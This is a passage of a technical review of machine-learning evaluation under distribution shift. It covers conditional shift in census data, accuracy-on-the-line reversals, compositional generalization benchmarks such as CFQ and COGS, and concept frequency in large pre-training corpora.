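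The satellite experiments compare images from before 2013 with images from 2016 onwards. Domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target data similar in a network's internal features, reduced the accuracy loss due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss due to conditional shift rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total hardly changed. This is direct evidence that a smaller distance in the feature space need not mean a smaller loss. It also shows that whether a shift counts as covariate or conditional depends on how the tester represents the inputs.

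DISDE can't separate the causes of a loss on inputs that are missing from the source data. In the second experiment, the source had no one over 25, so the method attributes the loss on older people to unfamiliar inputs by definition. That is correct here because the researchers drew both sets from one census and selected only by age. In a real shift, the relation between input and label might also differ for the unfamiliar cases, and DISDE couldn't detect this. The method doesn't work if the two sets share no inputs. It also requires labelled target data, so it can explain a loss but not forecast one.

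### Conditional shift in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to find out which kind of shift causes losses in tables of census and traffic data. They first looked at data sets that researchers often use to test models across demographic groups. In one of them, for example, the model trains on white men and predicts for non-white women. For each, they calculated the *relative regret*:

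(error of the source-trained model on the target ÷ lowest error any model of that type could reach there) − 1

The regret was small in these data sets, so a seemingly drastic change of population reduced accuracy only slightly. This was apparently because the relation between a person's characteristics and the outcome was much the same in both groups.

Other shifts reduced accuracy more. The table shows eight that Liu and colleagues selected. The losses and their causes are for one type of model, gradient-boosted decision trees. The last column covers 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between models' source and target accuracy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

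| Prediction task | Shift | Loss in points | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
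| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly under 25 to mostly over 25 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The income model lost about as much accuracy in Puerto Rico as it did when the mix of ages within California changed, but for different reasons. More data on older Californians should help with the change in ages. It would do little for Puerto Rico, because people there have different chances of earning over $50,000 than Californians with the same recorded characteristics.

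Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of places or times in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They attribute the loss mainly to conditional shift in most of these pairs, though their paper gives the share as 80% in one passage and 87% in another. Both figures leave out pairs with smaller losses, so they don't show that most shifts in tabular data are conditional.

The researchers suspect that missing columns are the main cause, and the Puerto Rico case supports this. When they added a column for how well each person speaks English, the accuracy loss in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, while accuracy in California stayed at about 82%. As with the unrecorded rain, what looked like a conditional shift was largely a change in something the original columns left out. The researchers describe this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. The improvement depended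 on someone guessing which column was missing.

To help with such guesses, they look for the people for whom the two places differ most. They train one model on source data and another on target data, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and fit a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people who work full-time in occupations such as management, finance and law. An analyst can then ask why their pay might differ between the two places, or collect more labels for that group.

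Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shifts to be rarer in image data, unless the labels are very noisy, because a person who labels an image usually sees the same pixels as the model. This may be partly why distances between images sometimes predict errors fairly well.

### Different shifts with identical inputs

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show that no distance between inputs can settle how harmful a shift is. In their simulation, the outcome has one recorded cause and one hidden cause. Another recorded variable, the *proxy*, depends partly on the hidden cause:

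outcome = hidden cause + recorded cause + noise

proxy = hidden cause − recorded cause + separate noise

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We can think of the outcome as how ill a patient is, the hidden cause as an infection, and the proxy as a blood test.

The variance of the hidden cause could rise by 8, so that infections differ more from patient to patient, or the variance of the noise in the proxy could rise by 8, as if the laboratory's instrument had become less precise. Either shift raises the variance of the blood test from 3 to 11 and leaves the rest of the input distribution unchanged. The inputs have the same distribution after both shifts, so any measure of their distance from the source gives the same value for both.

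The table gives the mean squared errors of two models trained before the shift, calculated from Zuo and Wang's formulas.

| Model uses | No shift | Hidden cause varies more | Proxy is noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cause only | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Recorded cause and proxy | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The model without the proxy becomes five times worse after one shift and no worse after the other. The best choice of model also changes, because the proxy helps when infections vary more but hurts when the instrument is imprecise. Zuo and Wang built a method that selects which variables to use based on the new inputs. When they simulated such a pair of shifts, it selected each option equally often under both, and its error fell between those of the two fixed models.

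This result depends on both shifts being possible. If a hospital knows that infections vary as much as before, a more variable blood test is good evidence of a faulty instrument. In a simulation without shifts that look alike in this way, using the new inputs to choose variables gave an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it.

Results on real data were mixed. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, treating each of 730 days as a separate environment. Ordinary regression had an error of 35.1. Choosing the variables for each day from that day's weather lowered this to 33.8, and adjusting every coefficient lowered it to 30.4. But when they predicted incomes in different US states, a version that adjusted every coefficient had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression.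 Alaska's inputs were far outside the range of the other states' inputs, so the model had not been trained on anything similar.

Hidden causes can also make covariate and conditional shifts occur together. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out that if a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the label, a change in how common that cause is can alter the inputs, the labels and the relation between them. In their illustration, the label rises with the input within each environment, but a regression trained on all the environments together has a negative slope.

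In such cases, a change in the inputs can be a sign that the labels now follow a different pattern, but it may not show how serious that difference is. The distance depends on how strongly the hidden cause affects the inputs, while the loss of accuracy also depends on how strongly it affects the label.

### Accuracy on the line

When many models are tested on the same shift, their accuracy on the new data often rises almost linearly with their accuracy on ordinary test data. Miller and colleagues described this pattern, known as *accuracy on the line*, in 2021.

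Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define it on the *probit* scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the conversion, the models are on the line when every one of them satisfies

|Φ<sup>−1</sup>(source accuracy) − a × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(target accuracy)| ≤ ε

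for the same a and a small ε. If a is 2, a model with 84% accuracy on the source gets about 69% on the target, and one with 98% gets about 84%.

A buyer who wants the best model for a new region could choose the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, without knowing how far the region is from the training data. But such a comparison can't show whether distance matters, because all the models face the same two data sets and the distance never varies. Distance may well affect the line itself. With a harsher shift, a could be 4, and the model with 84% would then fall to 60%. Finding out where the line lies requires labelled target data.

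*Agreement on the line* shows how to estimate the accuracy line's position without target labels. The tester measures how often two models give the same answer on the source and on the target. For many pairs of neural networks, these agreement rates lie close to a line. When accuracies lie close to a line too, the two lines are often nearly the same. The tester can then fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

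This works only if accuracy follows the same line, and checking that requires labels. Models can agree on wrong answers, especially if they learned the same misleading clue. Ranking models by agreement can favour the worse ones, as it did on the tissue slides in ODP-Bench.

Accuracy on the line also fails in many tabular data sets. Liu and colleagues found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy well for the two shifts that were mostly covariate (R² of 0.75 and 0.84), but less well for the six that were mostly conditional (R² between 0.04 and 0.51). They conclude that strong conditional shifts break this linear relationship. However, the comparison relies on only two covariate shifts, one of which they made by resampling. Among the other six, a larger conditional share was not associated with a weaker fit. The taxi data had the largest share and the best fit of the six, so something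 besides the type of shift must matter too.

### Subsets in which better models do worse

A line can also hold for a whole test set while the opposite is true in a large part of it. Suppose a new test set has two groups of images, and two models perform as follows:

| | Ordinary accuracy | First group (75% of images) | Second group (25%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 40% | 62.5% |
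| Model B | 90% | 68% | 80% | 71.0% |

Model B is better on ordinary data and on the new data as a whole, as accuracy on the line would predict. But it is worse on three quarters of the new images, which its overall accuracy doesn't show because it has a large lead in the second group.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such groups in standard test sets, using a method they call OODSelect. It needs no metadata, but it does need labels and a great many models:

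1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the source data and measure their ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which target samples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose how many samples to select, and give each sample an adjustable weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected samples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to the chosen number.
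5. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subset they report for each test set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Models | Samples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, demographic shift | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
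| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, new photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife, new camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. For the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 over the whole set and −0.77 over a selection of up to 1,000.

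Simpler ways of selecting samples did not reverse the correlation. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so using fewer samples doesn't explain the reversal. The samples that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so picking hard or mislabelled samples doesn't explain it either. A reversal requires samples that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong. We would expect such samples if the stronger models relied more on a clue that works in the source but misleads in the target.

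In the wildlife photographs, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out looked more like the training images, with the animal centred and in daylight. Of the selected X-rays, 68% showed a certain group of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set.

This is good evidence that a strong correlation over a whole test set can hide large reversals, but weaker evidence about how common or harmful they are. OODSelect chooses samples to make the correlation as negative as it can, so they will look worse than newly collected samples of the same kind. Testing other models guards against selecting for the quirks of particular models, but those models were still tested on the selected samples. A stricter test would be to describe the subset in words, such as "infrared photographs", collect new images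 that fit the description and check whether the reversal remains. The difference in pleural conditions is too small to serve as such a description.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a loss. In the example, Model B is only 2 points worse on the first group, but small differences like this across many models can produce a strongly negative correlation. One version of the paper says accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of pooling different samples, while the abstract of the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues says it "can be".

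Whether a reversal matters to a buyer depends on the mix of conditions in which the model will be used. Model B is the better choice unless the first group makes up more than about 95% of the images. A camera that takes only infrared photographs at night could easily exceed that share.

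## Can models handle new combinations of familiar parts?

Models can often handle new combinations of familiar parts if their training data contained many different combinations. Adding more examples of the same few combinations helps much less. Some apparent successes are misleading, because the correct answer for a new combination can be one that the model has already learned.

Researchers call this ability *compositional generalization*. To test it, they need training data that include each part but not the combination. For example, they can train a vehicle detector on rainy days and dry nights, then test it on rainy nights. If the training data contained no rain at all, failure on rainy nights would not show whether the detector can combine night with rain, because it was never trained on rain.

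SDCC for pairs counts both pairs that contain a new value and new pairs of familiar values. With ten factors of four values each, a single value missing from the training data, such as rain, leaves 36 pairs missing, one for each value of the other nine factors. A tester can separate the two cases by first calculating SDCC(test \ training) for t = 1, which is above 0 only if the test data contain a value missing from the training data.

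### Atoms and compounds

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to split data so that the test set contains the same parts (*atoms*) as the training set but in different combinations (*compounds*). In its simplest example, a model trains on the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question pattern is equally common in both sets.

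To measure how similar two sets are, they use

C<sub>α</sub>(P‖Q) = Σ p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> × q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of item k in the training set and q<sub>k</sub> its share in the test set. C is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.5</sub>(training atoms ‖ test atoms)

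compound divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.1</sub>(training compounds ‖ test compounds)

The exponent of 0.5 gives both sets equal weight. The exponent of 0.1 makes the result depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in the training set, and much less on how often. As the exponent approaches 0, compound divergence approaches the share of compounds in the test set, counted with repeats, that never occur in training. Compound divergence is therefore close to a version of SDCC(test \ training) that gives common combinations more weight.

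For example, suppose a detector's data have this mix:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1% | 49% |
| Day, rain | 49% | 1% |
| Night, dry | 49% | 1% |
| Night, rain | 1% | 49% |

Each set is half day and half night, and half dry and half rainy, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is 0.31. It would be 0.72 with an exponent of 0.5, and 1 if the sets shared no combinations. Like SDCC, compound divergence falls sharply when the training set gains a few examples of a missing combination.

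Keysers and colleagues applied the method to their data set CFQ, which has 239,357 questions about films, companies and people. The model must translate each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used, so the atoms and compounds are known exactly. Another program built the splits by adding one question at a time to the training or test set, choosing each to keep both divergences near their targets. The hardest splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

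The researchers did the same with SCAN, an older and simpler data set in which a model turns commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into a list of actions. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of neural network.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, hardest splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, hardest splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
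| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The models still scored above 95% on random splits of CFQ when trained on a tenth of the training questions, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the fall. A typical error was to leave out part of a question. For example, the best model's query for a question about someone who "executive produced and edited" three films covered only the editing.

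Between the two extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.88. The hardest splits also have longer queries in the test set than in the training set, which can itself cause errors. But differences in length explained accuracy far less well than compound divergence did, with an R² of 0.11 to 0.22. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the same relationship holds for networks designed for compositional generalization.

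*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends compound divergence to non-synthetic data and requires only that every atom in the test set appear at least once in training. Some atoms can therefore be very rare in training, so some errors on such a split may come from atoms that the model has hardly seen.

### What later models achieve

The low scores of 2019 came from fairly small networks that had learned only from the training questions. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) report that a large language model got 95% of the questions right on the hardest CFQ splits. The best earlier result, from a specialized network, was below 91%.

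Their method guides the model through each question in three steps:

1. Prompts with worked examples show the model how to break the question into nested phrases.
2. A program picks training examples that together illustrate as many of those phrases as possible, from a pool of 1,000 (about 1% of the training data).
3. The model translates simpler questions first, and each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next.

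The same method scored 99.2% on COGS, another translation task with deliberate gaps in its training data. An earlier, simpler version scored 99.7% on SCAN with 14 examples.

These results show that the 2019 scores did not reflect a general limit of neural networks. They are weaker evidence that the language model combines parts on its own, because people wrote the prompts that showed it how to break down the questions. The researchers also made the queries easier by replacing database codes with readable words and removing redundant clauses. Some of the combinations may also have been in the model's pre-training data, whose contents nobody outside the developer knows. *CompoST* (2025) still describes unseen combinations as consistently difficult for all kinds of model, but bases this mainly on the early results for CFQ and COGS.

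The training method also affects how well a model handles new combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the correct output piece by piece, with reinforcement learning that rewards it for the finished answer. Reinforcement learning gave better results. The models with ordinary fine-tuning tended to overfit the most frequent combinations in the training data, which is another reason to record how often each combination occurs.

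### Variety in the training data

Small transformers do well on some of the gaps between training and test data in COGS and badly on others. They can usually handle "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence, even though the word occurs in training only as a subject. They usually fail when the test uses phrases such as "the cake on the plate" as subjects, after training has shown them only as objects. Several researchers concluded from this failure that transformers are bad at recombining structures, as opposed to words.

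Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, blame the data instead. COGS has many nouns but very few ways to build a noun phrase. They define *type diversity* as the number of ways to build a given type of phrase, and they varied it in COGS, in a related data set and in over a hundred versions of SCAN. Higher type diversity was associated with better accuracy on new combinations, and the relationship was equally strong for words and structures.

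They note that this conflicts with the idea that compound divergence explains the difficulty. The two findings may be compatible, because adding unusual constructions to the training set can make it less like the test set, which raises compound divergence, while also teaching the model a more general rule. Keysers and colleagues compared different splits of one data set with a nearly constant mix of atoms, so their experiment could not reveal this effect. Compound divergence may therefore be a good guide to which split of a data set is harder but a poor guide to which of two data sets is better to train on.

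Moisio and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether such tests are fair. Some researchers argue that a model has no basis for translating "the cake on the plate" as a subject if it has only seen such phrases as objects. Moisio and colleagues reply that the lack of such examples makes the task harder but still reasonable.

The objection is stronger outside language. In COGS, the meaning of a sentence follows from its parts by design, but a rainy night can contain effects absent from both rainy days and dry nights, such as headlights reflected in a wet road. A detector could handle rain and darkness perfectly when they occur separately and still misclassify a reflection as a vehicle.

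### Combinations that are new in name only

A test combination can be absent from the training data and still require nothing new from the model. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, demonstrate this with small transformers that predict the output of short programs. Each program applies two to six functions, one after another, to random strings of six different letters. The functions come from one of two sets:

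- The *diverse* set sorts the letters, moves each letter one place along the alphabet, keeps only the vowels, finds the most common letter, joins two strings, or joins them without repeating letters.
- The *uniform* set consists of six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with a different one.

*Direct* models learned only from the final output, while *step-by-step* models also learned from the output after each function. The researchers trained both kinds on a random 80% of the possible sequences of functions and tested them on the other 20%. All the models reached 90 to 100% accuracy when applying the training sequences to new strings.

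On the uniform set, step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, and direct models got every one wrong. This was true even for programs of only two functions. For programs of six, the direct models had trained on 576 of the 720 possible orders and still scored 0% on the remaining 144. A network with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern. On the diverse set, however, direct models got many new sequences right, especially for longer programs.

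Different sequences of the diverse functions often give the same result, which Pruthi and colleagues call *composition equivalence*. Sorting "dab" and then replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet gives "bce", and so does replacing the letters first and then sorting. The two orders can differ only for strings that contain z, which wraps around to a. If one order is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a direct model can answer correctly without having learned to combine the functions. The researchers found no composition equivalence when they checked the random substitution tables.

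To test this explanation, they compared every pair of six-function sequences from the diverse set on 1,000 inputs. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched for at least 1% of the inputs, and put linked sequences in the same class. Then they built splits that varied the share of test sequences with a member of their class in the training set.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
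|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

No test sequence in these splits appears in the training set, so a simple check for unseen combinations would give the same result for every split.

The result depends on how strictly a tester defines equivalence. In another run, accuracy with no equivalents in training was 4% under the 1% rule. Accuracy was 84% when two sequences had to match on 95% of inputs to count as equivalent, because sequences that matched on most, but fewer than 95%, of inputs now counted as different and could stay in the training data.

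These splits change more than equivalence. The sequences in a class often end with the same functions, so removing the class from training also removes some of the contexts in which those functions appear. The uniform set provides a cleaner test. When the researchers added a seventh function that leaves the string unchanged, direct models went from 0% to nearly perfect accuracy on a random split. Moving this function elsewhere in the program doesn't alter the result, so most test programs had an exact equivalent in training. Test designers often use such a function as padding and can inflate the scores without noticing.

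Step-by-step models also took shortcuts on the diverse set, sometimes giving the right final output after wrong intermediate ones. On the uniform set, which has no equivalents, the final output was right exactly as often as all the steps were right.

### Familiar functions in unfamiliar places

A function can be common in training but rare in the position where the test uses it. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares how often each item occurs in the test set with how often it occurs in training:

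KL(test ‖ training) = Σ q<sub>i</sub> × ln(q<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

As before, q<sub>i</sub> is the share in the test set and p<sub>i</sub> is the share in training. The *position-wise* shift is the KL divergence for the functions in each position of the program, averaged over the positions. The *pair-wise* shift is the KL divergence for neighbouring pairs of functions.

Suppose the training and test sets contain these programs:

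| Program | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, vowels, most common | 40% | – |
| Sort, union, join | 40% | – |
| Shift, vowels, join | 10% | – |
| Shift, union, most common | 10% | – |
| Sort, vowels, join | – | 10% |
| Sort, union, most common | – | 10% |
| Shift, vowels, most common | – | 40% |
| Shift, union, join | – | 40% |

Sort comes first in 80% of the training programs and 20% of the test programs, while shift comes first in 20% of the training programs and 80% of the test programs. The KL divergence for the first position is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.83. The second and third positions have the same mix in both sets, so their divergence is 0, and the position-wise shift is 0.83/3, or 0.28. The pair-wise shift is 0.42. If no training program began with shift, both the position-wise and pair-wise shifts would be infinite.

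If each position is a factor, SDCC(test \ training) is 0 for t = 2, because every pair of functions in the test set also occurs in training. For t = 3 it is 1, because every complete program is new. Most test programs begin in a way that is uncommon in training, but neither figure reflects this.

Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise shift grew, for both sets of functions and for both direct and step-by-step models. The pair-wise shift also lowered accuracy on the diverse set, but on the uniform set it did so only when some pairs were almost entirely missing from training. Skewed sampling also left fewer different sequences to train on, as few as 50 instead of 360, so the researchers trained other models on equally few sequences without any shift. The models trained with the shift were still less accurate than these, although the difference on the diverse set was smaller than before.

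Program length had a similar effect. Step-by-step models trained on programs of one length did well on programs of nearly the same length and much worse on others. The position-wise and pair-wise shifts also grew with distance from the training length.

### A test on real programs

Pruthi and colleagues repeated the equivalence test with Llama 3 8B, a pre-trained language model, on code from LiveCodeBench. This benchmark contains several solutions to each programming problem, and the model has to predict each solution's output. The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They added four of the six solutions to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine problems, keeping the total number of examples constant.

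Fine-tuning on data that contained no solutions to the nine problems raised accuracy on them only slightly. Accuracy rose substantially when the data included other solutions to the same problems. The effect remained after the functions' names were replaced with random strings, so the model wasn't simply matching names to answers.

The result agrees with the controlled experiments but is less conclusive. Two solutions to the same problem often share loops, conditions and input types, so the model may have benefited from similar code rather than from the identical overall function. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for such differences and do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. The experiment also used only nine problems and a model of modest size, so it does not show how the strongest current models behave.

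### What coverage counts miss

The experiments with functions suggest that an uncovered combination may be harmless because it requires nothing the model hasn't already learned. Suppose a camera brightens its night images so much that snow under a full moon looks like snow on a cloudy day. A detector with no training images of "night, snow" would have nothing new to learn, but the pair would still count as missing. This may be one reason some of the gaps described earlier had no measurable effect.

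Conversely, a covered combination may be rare in the context that matters. A detector's training data might include 500 images of rainy nights, nearly all from one car park. The pair "night, rain" is covered and not rare, but rainy nights on a motorway are almost absent. Counting how often each 3-way interaction occurs would reveal this gap if someone had recorded the location.

Functional novelty is harder to check for images than for programs. A tester can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results, but can't do that with two kinds of weather. The best substitute is probably the distance from the uncovered images to their nearest training images, which has the limitations described earlier.

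### Objects from unfamiliar angles

Experiments with images also show the benefit of varied combinations. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image classifier, to recognize both an object and the angle it was seen from. One of their data sets has computer-generated street scenes with five car models seen from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations. Another has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles.

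The researchers withheld one angle of each object from training, and each angle was withheld for exactly one object. A network might train on images of a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then be tested on a Thunderbird from the side. The researchers varied how many of the other combinations of object and angle appeared in training but kept the total number of images the same, so more combinations meant fewer images of each.

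Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially as the networks trained on more of the other combinations. Accuracy on the familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the total number of training images was fixed and each combination therefore had fewer.

More combinations could also help simply by including angles closer to the withheld ones. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the closest angles and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy still rose, even as the added images became less like the test images. The nearest images were in the training set from the start, so distance to the nearest training image could not have predicted this improvement.

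The network's design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the object and one for the angle, did much better on withheld combinations than a single network with shared layers. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, so someone choosing by ordinary test accuracy could easily have picked the design that was worse on withheld ones. The separate networks still did better with an eighth as many neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference. Their individual neurons were more likely to respond to one object from every angle, or to one angle whatever the object. This would explain the better results, but the evidence is correlational.

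### More images or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared adding images with adding combinations of values for two attributes, such as colour and digit, or shape and orientation. When each attribute had three values and training paired each value with two of its three possible partners, their networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairs. On withheld pairs, accuracy in recognizing digits fell by about 78%. Accuracy on other attributes fell much less, and in every data set it fell by only 3 to 17% for at least one attribute.

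Training on four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80% lower. However, each value was paired with only one other value in the training data, which made the task nearly impossible. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can't tell whether the label "3" refers to the shape or the colour, and adding more red 3s doesn't change that. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much extra data would help if the correlation were imperfect.

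Adding combinations had a much larger effect:

| Share of all combinations in training | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most data sets |

These percentages come from simple images with two labelled attributes, so they are not targets for real data. But the networks had to be trained on most of the combinations before they handled the rest reliably, which is discouraging for anyone whose data has ten factors and hundreds of possible pairs.

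The networks that did well had also learned a simpler internal structure, in which each value contributed separately to the features. Suppose a detector represents dry days as the point (1, 1), dry nights as (4, 1) and rainy days as (1, 3). Night adds (3, 0) and rain adds (0, 2), so rainy nights should be at (4, 3). A rule that recognizes rain when the second number is above 2 will then work at night without any training images of rainy nights.

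Uselis and colleagues prove that if features add up exactly like this and the contributions are independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. In their design, the combinations overlap to form a chain linking every value to every other. If day and dusk occurred only with sun and fog, and night and dawn only with rain and snow, each value would still have two combinations, but no image would connect the two groups, and the data would not determine how to classify foggy nights.

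The proof describes an ideal case that no network reached. The researchers also tested pre-trained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, by assuming that the models' features add up in this way and estimating each value's contribution from two combinations. The best model classified over 90% of the withheld combinations correctly for some attributes, such as colour and background, but did much worse for others. When the researchers instead trained a small classifier on these features, all the pre-trained models did better than a network trained from scratch, but they too improved as the classifier saw more combinations.

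## What can be measured when training data are vast or undisclosed?

If a developer publishes its training data, testers can count how often a concept appears in them and search for the training examples nearest to a test item, even among hundreds of millions of images. If the data are secret, testers can only rule out some explanations for a high score. For example, they can show that a model did not memorize a test item, but they cannot tell how many similar items it learned from.

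Most of the measures described so far need a complete list of training examples and their attributes. Large pre-trained models learn from text and images collected across the web, which nobody has labelled by factors such as weather or time of day. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models on 30 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Few developers release the training data for such models.

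### Searching an open corpus

Simple coverage figures are of little use at this scale, because nearly every word is covered. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares two collections of web text, each used to train a language model of the same size on 60 billion tokens. Both collections contained 99.99% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a test of school science. The model trained on the collection whose word frequencies were closer to the test's scored 73.7%, and the other scored 70.2%. A comparison of two collections can't establish that word frequency caused the difference, and the better one was a selection of educational text, which may have contained more science.

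Counting longer sequences is more informative. Researchers build a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase then stand next to each other, so a program can count them without reading the whole corpus. An *infini-gram model*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines, uses these counts to predict the next word:

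P(word) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

The context is the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus. If that run is "sat on the", which occurs 200 times, and "mat" follows it 50 times, the probability of "mat" is 25%.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a search tool for OLMo, a family of language models with published training data. Within seconds, the tool finds passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, which contain several trillion tokens. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from the matching document, and the tool misses sources that the model has reworded.

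To find reworded sources, researchers look for the nearest texts in a feature space, as they do with images. This is much slower. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to process 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data.

### How often a concept appears

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied how accuracy depends on the number of training images that show a concept. Many of the models tested were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", meaning without training on labelled examples of the classes, by comparing the image with captions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and choosing the closest.

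The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. For each concept, they found the training captions that mention it, used an image-tagging program to find the training images that show it, and counted the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched. The check on images matters because captions often leave things out. In one of the five training collections, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of the pairs.

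Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(number of training images)

Suppose CLIP recognizes 30% of goldfish after training on 100 goldfish images and 40% after 1,000. If each tenfold increase in images continued to add 10 percentage points, it would need 10,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The same pattern appeared across network designs and sizes, in image search, and in programs that generate images.

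Frequent concepts probably also have more training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained on a collection of 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

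The artificial images control better for difficulty. If rare concepts were simply harder to recognize, accuracy should not follow concept frequencies in a new collection, provided those frequencies differ enough from the web's. A stricter test would change how often one concept appears and retrain the model. The published lines also average accuracy over many concepts with similar counts, so they predict accuracy on a single concept less well than they appear to.

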